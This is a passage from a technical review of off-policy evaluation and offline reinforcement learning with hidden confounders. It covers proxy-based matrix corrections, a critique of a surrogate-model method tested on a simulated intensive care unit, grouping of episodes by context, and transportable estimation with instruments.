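The analyst can use the records to check the part of the last condition that concerns the matrix, but checking the first two conditions requires knowledge of the hospital. Small violations can matter because the formula extrapolates. If the ambulance journey lowered survival by two percentage points, the estimate would be 86.3% when the true rate was 81.6%. The formula also amplifies chance errors. Even if the test percentages were known exactly, independent errors of one point in the two survival rates would typically produce an error of 3.4 points in the result.

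### Past and present observations as proxies

In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020) extend this result to sequences of decisions. They consider a POMDP in which the demonstrator sees the hidden state but the learner sees only the observations. In one of their examples, a learner watches traffic through cameras above intersections. Rested drivers go faster than tired ones and have fewer accidents, so a learner that can't see tiredness may conclude that speed is safe.

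A sequence can supply its own proxies. The previous observation $o_{t-1}$ takes the place of the ambulance, and the present observation $o_t$ takes the place of the blood test. Both are related to the present hidden state, and the demonstrator chooses $a_t$ only afterwards. For each step $k$ after the first, the method computes a weight matrix from the records:

$$B_k = P(O_k|a_k,O_{k-1})^{-1}\,P(O_k,o_{k-1}|a_{k-1},O_{k-2})$$

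The inverse undoes the selection caused by the demonstrator's choice of $a_k$, and the other factor carries information forward from the step before. The distribution of the reward at step $t$ under a new policy $\pi$ is then

$$P_\pi(r_t) = \sum \Big[\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi(a_k|h_k)\Big]\,P(r_t,o_t|a_t,O_{t-1})\;B_t B_{t-1}\cdots B_0$$

where the sum covers all sequences of observations and actions, and $h_k$ is the observable history at step $k$. The first matrix, $B_0 = P(O_0|a_0,O_{-1})^{-1}P(O_0)$, needs an observation from before the first decision. With only one decision, the formula reduces to the hospital calculation.

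There must be at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and the matrices must have inverses. Tennenholtz and colleagues warn that estimating the inverses of large matrices can cause large errors or require very large samples. Their second theorem uses smaller matrices by separating the state into a visible part and a hidden part. It assumes that the hidden part emits its own signal, such as a nurse's rating of the patient's frailty. The matrices need only as many rows and columns as the hidden part has values. The theorem also requires that, given the present hidden part, the action and the next visible state, the previous visible state doesn't help to predict the next hidden part. A fixed context always meets this requirement because its next value is its present value.

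### A simulated intensive care unit

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos apply the first theorem to contextual MDPs. They plan with a surrogate model, an ordinary MDP that stands in for the contextual one. Its rewards come from the weight matrices, with the previous and present states as proxies, and its transition probabilities come directly from the records. The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so it favours actions with high estimated values but does not always take the best one.

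They test the method on a simulated patient who is stable, borderline, deteriorating or critical. Over nine hours, a doctor repeatedly chooses between conservative, moderate and aggressive treatment. The patient also has a low-risk or high-risk profile, which the doctor sees but the records omit. The profile stays fixed and affects the response to treatment and the reward. The reward is higher for better health and slightly lower for more intensive treatment.

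In 1,000 simulated episodes, the surrogate's policy earned about 1.4% more than a naive learner's. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos give no margin of error for this difference. They also compared each model's forecast of the patient's state with the true distribution. The naive model was accurate one step ahead, but its errors then grew quickly and were larger than the surrogate's from the second step onwards.

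Two problems weaken the claim that the method corrects for confounding. The first is that the proof inverts two matrices that aren't square, so they don't have the kind of inverse the proof needs. The complete hidden state is the pair of health state and risk profile, which has $4 \times 2 = 8$ values, but the learner observes only the health state, which has four. The matrix that gives the probability of each pair for each previous health state is therefore eight by four, and the matrix that links the pair to the present health state is four by eight. More data can't help, and the same mismatch arises in every contextual MDP with two or more contexts if the learner observes only the state.

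A user of the method might not notice, because the algorithm inverts a four-by-four matrix that contains only health states. That matrix may well have an inverse, in which case the algorithm returns an answer that the theorem doesn't support. For example, the two-lever problem has a single state, so the observed matrix and every weight matrix are the number 1, and the formula returns the naive estimate unchanged. With the perfect expert's records, that estimate is a reward of 1 per pull, although the causal effect is ½.

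The other problem is that the method does not correct the transitions. The surrogate uses

$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_u P(s'|s,a,u)\,P(u|s,a)$$

and $P(u|s,a)$ depends on when the demonstrator chose $a$. These are the naive transition probabilities from the earlier section, which put the grid robot's chance of climbing towards the red goal at 0.46 instead of 0.18. If high-risk patients get aggressive treatment more often, the surrogate underestimates how well an average patient would respond to it. So even with perfect reward estimates, the learner would plan with a biased model of what treatment does to the patient's health.

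The biased transitions are also unnecessary if the theorem's conditions hold. The formula gives the average reward at every step under any policy that uses only the observations, and adding these averages gives the policy's return without a transition model.

The surrogate's better forecasts don't show that the correction worked either. By definition, the surrogate averages the transitions over contexts as the naive model does, and changing the rewards doesn't change which states patients move to. The improvement presumably comes from fitting the transitions and the policy together. The simulation therefore shows a small gain in one task, for unclear reasons.

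### Using longer stretches of the record

Treating several consecutive states as one does not solve the problem of having too few observations, because the number of hidden states grows too. In the intensive care example, two consecutive health states have 16 possible values, more than the eight hidden pairs. But if the learner redefines the state as the last two health states, the hidden state becomes those two health states plus the risk profile, with 32 possible values. There are twice as many hidden states as observations, however long the window is.

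It works better to hold the visible state fixed and use other parts of the window as evidence about the context alone. With two contexts, a two-by-two matrix for each visible state can then be enough. On the two levers, this recovers the right answer. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the wrong lever a tenth of the time, independently on each pull. The naive estimate for lever A is 0.9. To correct the estimate for the third pull, use the first two pulls as proxies and look at episodes in which the third pull was A:

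| Episodes where the third pull was A | Second pull was A | Third pull paid |
|---|---|---|
| First pull was A | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| First pull was B | 50% | 50% |

Across all episodes, the second pull is A half the time. The second row already matches this figure, so the corrected estimate is 0.5, which is the causal effect. The calculation works only if the demonstrator makes mistakes, because a perfect expert never pulls B and then A in the same episode, and the second row would be empty.

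Kwon and colleagues give general conditions under which short sequences reveal hidden contexts. For each visible state, they consider short histories that end there and short tests that start there. A test is a sequence of actions with the rewards and states that follow. The test probabilities must be linearly independent across contexts, meaning that no context's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. The histories must also distinguish the contexts. However, they assume that whoever collects the sequences can't see the context. A demonstrator who sees the context also chooses later actions based on it, so a test that includes those actions mixes the environment's response with the demonstrator's choices.

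Windows could therefore fix the intensive care method, but this would require a new proof and different matrices. The analyst would need two parts of the record that are related only through the risk profile once the relevant health states are known, and would also have to correct the transitions. Each additional visible state, action and time step divides the records into smaller groups, which makes the matrix inverses less reliable.

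### Grouping recorded episodes by context

If the context stays fixed, an analyst may be able to work out which episodes share one. Kausik and colleagues use this idea to evaluate a policy that can't see the context:

1. Sort the recorded episodes into groups with similar transitions, one group for each context.
2. Estimate the probability $P(u)$ of each context from the size of its group.
3. Estimate the policy's value $V_u(\pi)$ separately in each group, using an ordinary method for unconfounded records.
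4. Average these values: $V(\pi) = \sum_u P(u)\,V_u(\pi)$.

This removes the confounding because all episodes in a group share the same context, so within a group the demonstrator's choices depend only on the recorded state and chance. The final average also correctly accounts for the context persisting throughout an episode, because it combines results from evaluating the policy over whole episodes in each context.

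The two-lever problem has only one state, so an analyst would have to group the episodes by their rewards instead of their transitions. If the demonstrator errs a tenth of the time, the analyst can see that lever A gives a reward in group A and lever B doesn't, and that the opposite is true in group B. Always pulling A therefore gives a reward of 10 in one group and 0 in the other, or 5 on average. A perfect expert's episodes are just as easy to group, but group B contains no pulls of A, so the analyst can't estimate their reward without further assumptions.

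Kausik and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if several conditions hold. The demonstrator must try the actions and reach the states that the new policy would. For every pair of contexts, some state and action must occur reasonably often in both and lead to clearly different next states. Episodes must also be long enough for the demonstrator's behaviour to settle into a stable pattern, and somewhat longer if there are many episodes to sort. Kausik and colleagues show that no method can entirely avoid the need for long episodes. The method also requires the number of contexts as an input.

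They tested it on a sepsis simulator after hiding whether each patient had diabetes. Glucose readings would have made diabetes easy to detect, so they hid those too during the grouping step. With episodes of 60 steps, their method clearly outperformed versions that ignored the hidden context, both at estimating a policy's value and at improving it. A standard grouping algorithm with random starting values generally did worse than one designed for this kind of data. The intensive care example has only nine hourly decisions, so either algorithm would have much less data per patient.

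Methods that don't group the episodes can give wrong estimates when the context persists, even if the demonstrator's choices don't depend on it. Kausik and colleagues construct such a problem, in which the true value of a policy grows in proportion to the number of steps $H$. A standard method that works backwards one step at a time gives an estimate that grows no faster than $\log H$, even with unlimited data.

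### When the context changes at every step

These methods lose the evidence they rely on when the context is redrawn at every step. If the paying lever changed at random before each pull, the first pull would give no information about the third. The second pull would then be A in half of all episodes in both rows of the lever table, and two identical points don't determine a line. Equivalently, the matrix would have identical columns and therefore no inverse. Tennenholtz and colleagues and Venkatesh and Malikopoulos both note that their assumptions fail in this case. Grouping also fails, because an episode no longer has a single context.

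The shop manager's hidden factor is of this kind, so the analyst would need two separate signals from the same day. A supplier's price quote and a count of customers before opening might qualify if they are related to each other, the decision and the profit only in the ways the hospital formula allows. Without such signals, the analyst can use bounds instead.

Once the one-step effects are known, however, planning is easier in the shop than with a fixed context, because averaging over the hidden factor gives an exact MDP. With a fixed context, the effects may be easier to identify from the records, but the learner must then plan with a belief about the context or accept the limits of a policy that ignores it.

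### When the environment changes too

The methods so far assume that the learner will act in the environment that produced the records. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, by Liao, Ren and Yang, drops this assumption. It combines two sets of confounded records, neither of which matches the environment where the learner will act.

One of its examples is influenza control. Officials may have records of the same strain in other regions and of related strains in their own region. Suppose closing schools prevents 30 cases per thousand people in a cold week and 10 in a mild one. If 80% of weeks are cold in the other region, closures there prevent 26 cases on average. In the officials' own region only 20% of weeks are cold, so the right figure is $0.2(30) + 0.8(10) = 14$. The first set of records supplies the effect for each kind of weather, and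 the second supplies how often each kind occurs. In general, with $x$ for the additional variable,

$$E^*[r|s,do(a)] = \sum_x E^{(1)}[r|s,x,do(a)]\;P^{(2)}(x|s)$$

where the star marks the learner's environment and the numbers mark the two sources. A similar formula gives the average next state. The action must not affect $x$, and $x$ must be unrelated to the hidden context among cases with the same state.

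The first term is still a causal effect, so confounding can distort its estimate. Liao, Ren and Yang estimate it with an instrument, a recorded variable that influences the action, is unrelated to the hidden context, and affects the outcome only through the action. If officials can close schools only after a scheduled council meeting, the meeting dates may qualify. Suppose closures occur in 70% of weeks after a meeting and 20% of other weeks, and weeks after a meeting have five fewer cases per thousand people. If closures have the same effect in every week, each one prevents $5/(0.7 - 0.2) = 10$ cases per thousand people. This method doesn't require the context to persist, so it can work where past observations fail as proxies.

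The method also requires the instrument to be informative enough to separate the effects of all the actions, and the first source to cover the values of $x$ that the learner will encounter. For sequences of decisions, the analysis assumes normally distributed noise in the next state. Under these and some technical conditions, planning for the worst model compatible with the data gives a policy whose shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes in the smaller dataset.

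Liao, Ren and Yang tested the method in two simulations built to have the structure it requires. One involved a single decision, and the other had four states, four actions and five steps. They compared the complete method with versions that left out a part. The table gives the approximate errors with the largest datasets, or the level at which the errors settled.

| Method | Error in estimated effects, one decision | Reward lost, five decisions |
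|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| No instruments | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| First source only | 0.24 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Second source only | 0.37 | – |
| Both sources pooled, no correction | 0.31 | 0.44 |

In the five-step task, the complete method's loss fell from 0.119 with 1,000 episodes per source to 0.005 with 32,000. The other methods stopped improving, as expected if their remaining error was bias. Their losses also grew with the length of the episode, while the complete method's stayed level. In the single-decision task, weaker instruments made the complete method's policy worse. The version tested on the five-step task planned with its best estimates instead of the worst compatible model, so this experiment does not directly test the policy the guarantee covers.

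The method applies only if the reward is a function of recorded variables plus noise, and any effect of the hidden context on the noise is the same for every action. The context can then make a situation better or worse, but it can't change which action gives the highest immediate reward. These assumptions rule out the two-lever example, where the context decides which lever gives the reward, and the hospital example, where the drug raises survival by 20 points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones.

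The method also assumes, when planning, that the learner's environment is an ordinary MDP in the visible state. This assumption is correct if the hidden context takes a fresh value at every step. If the context is fixed, the learner can choose a poor plan, as the grid robot did, even if it estimates every one-step effect correctly.
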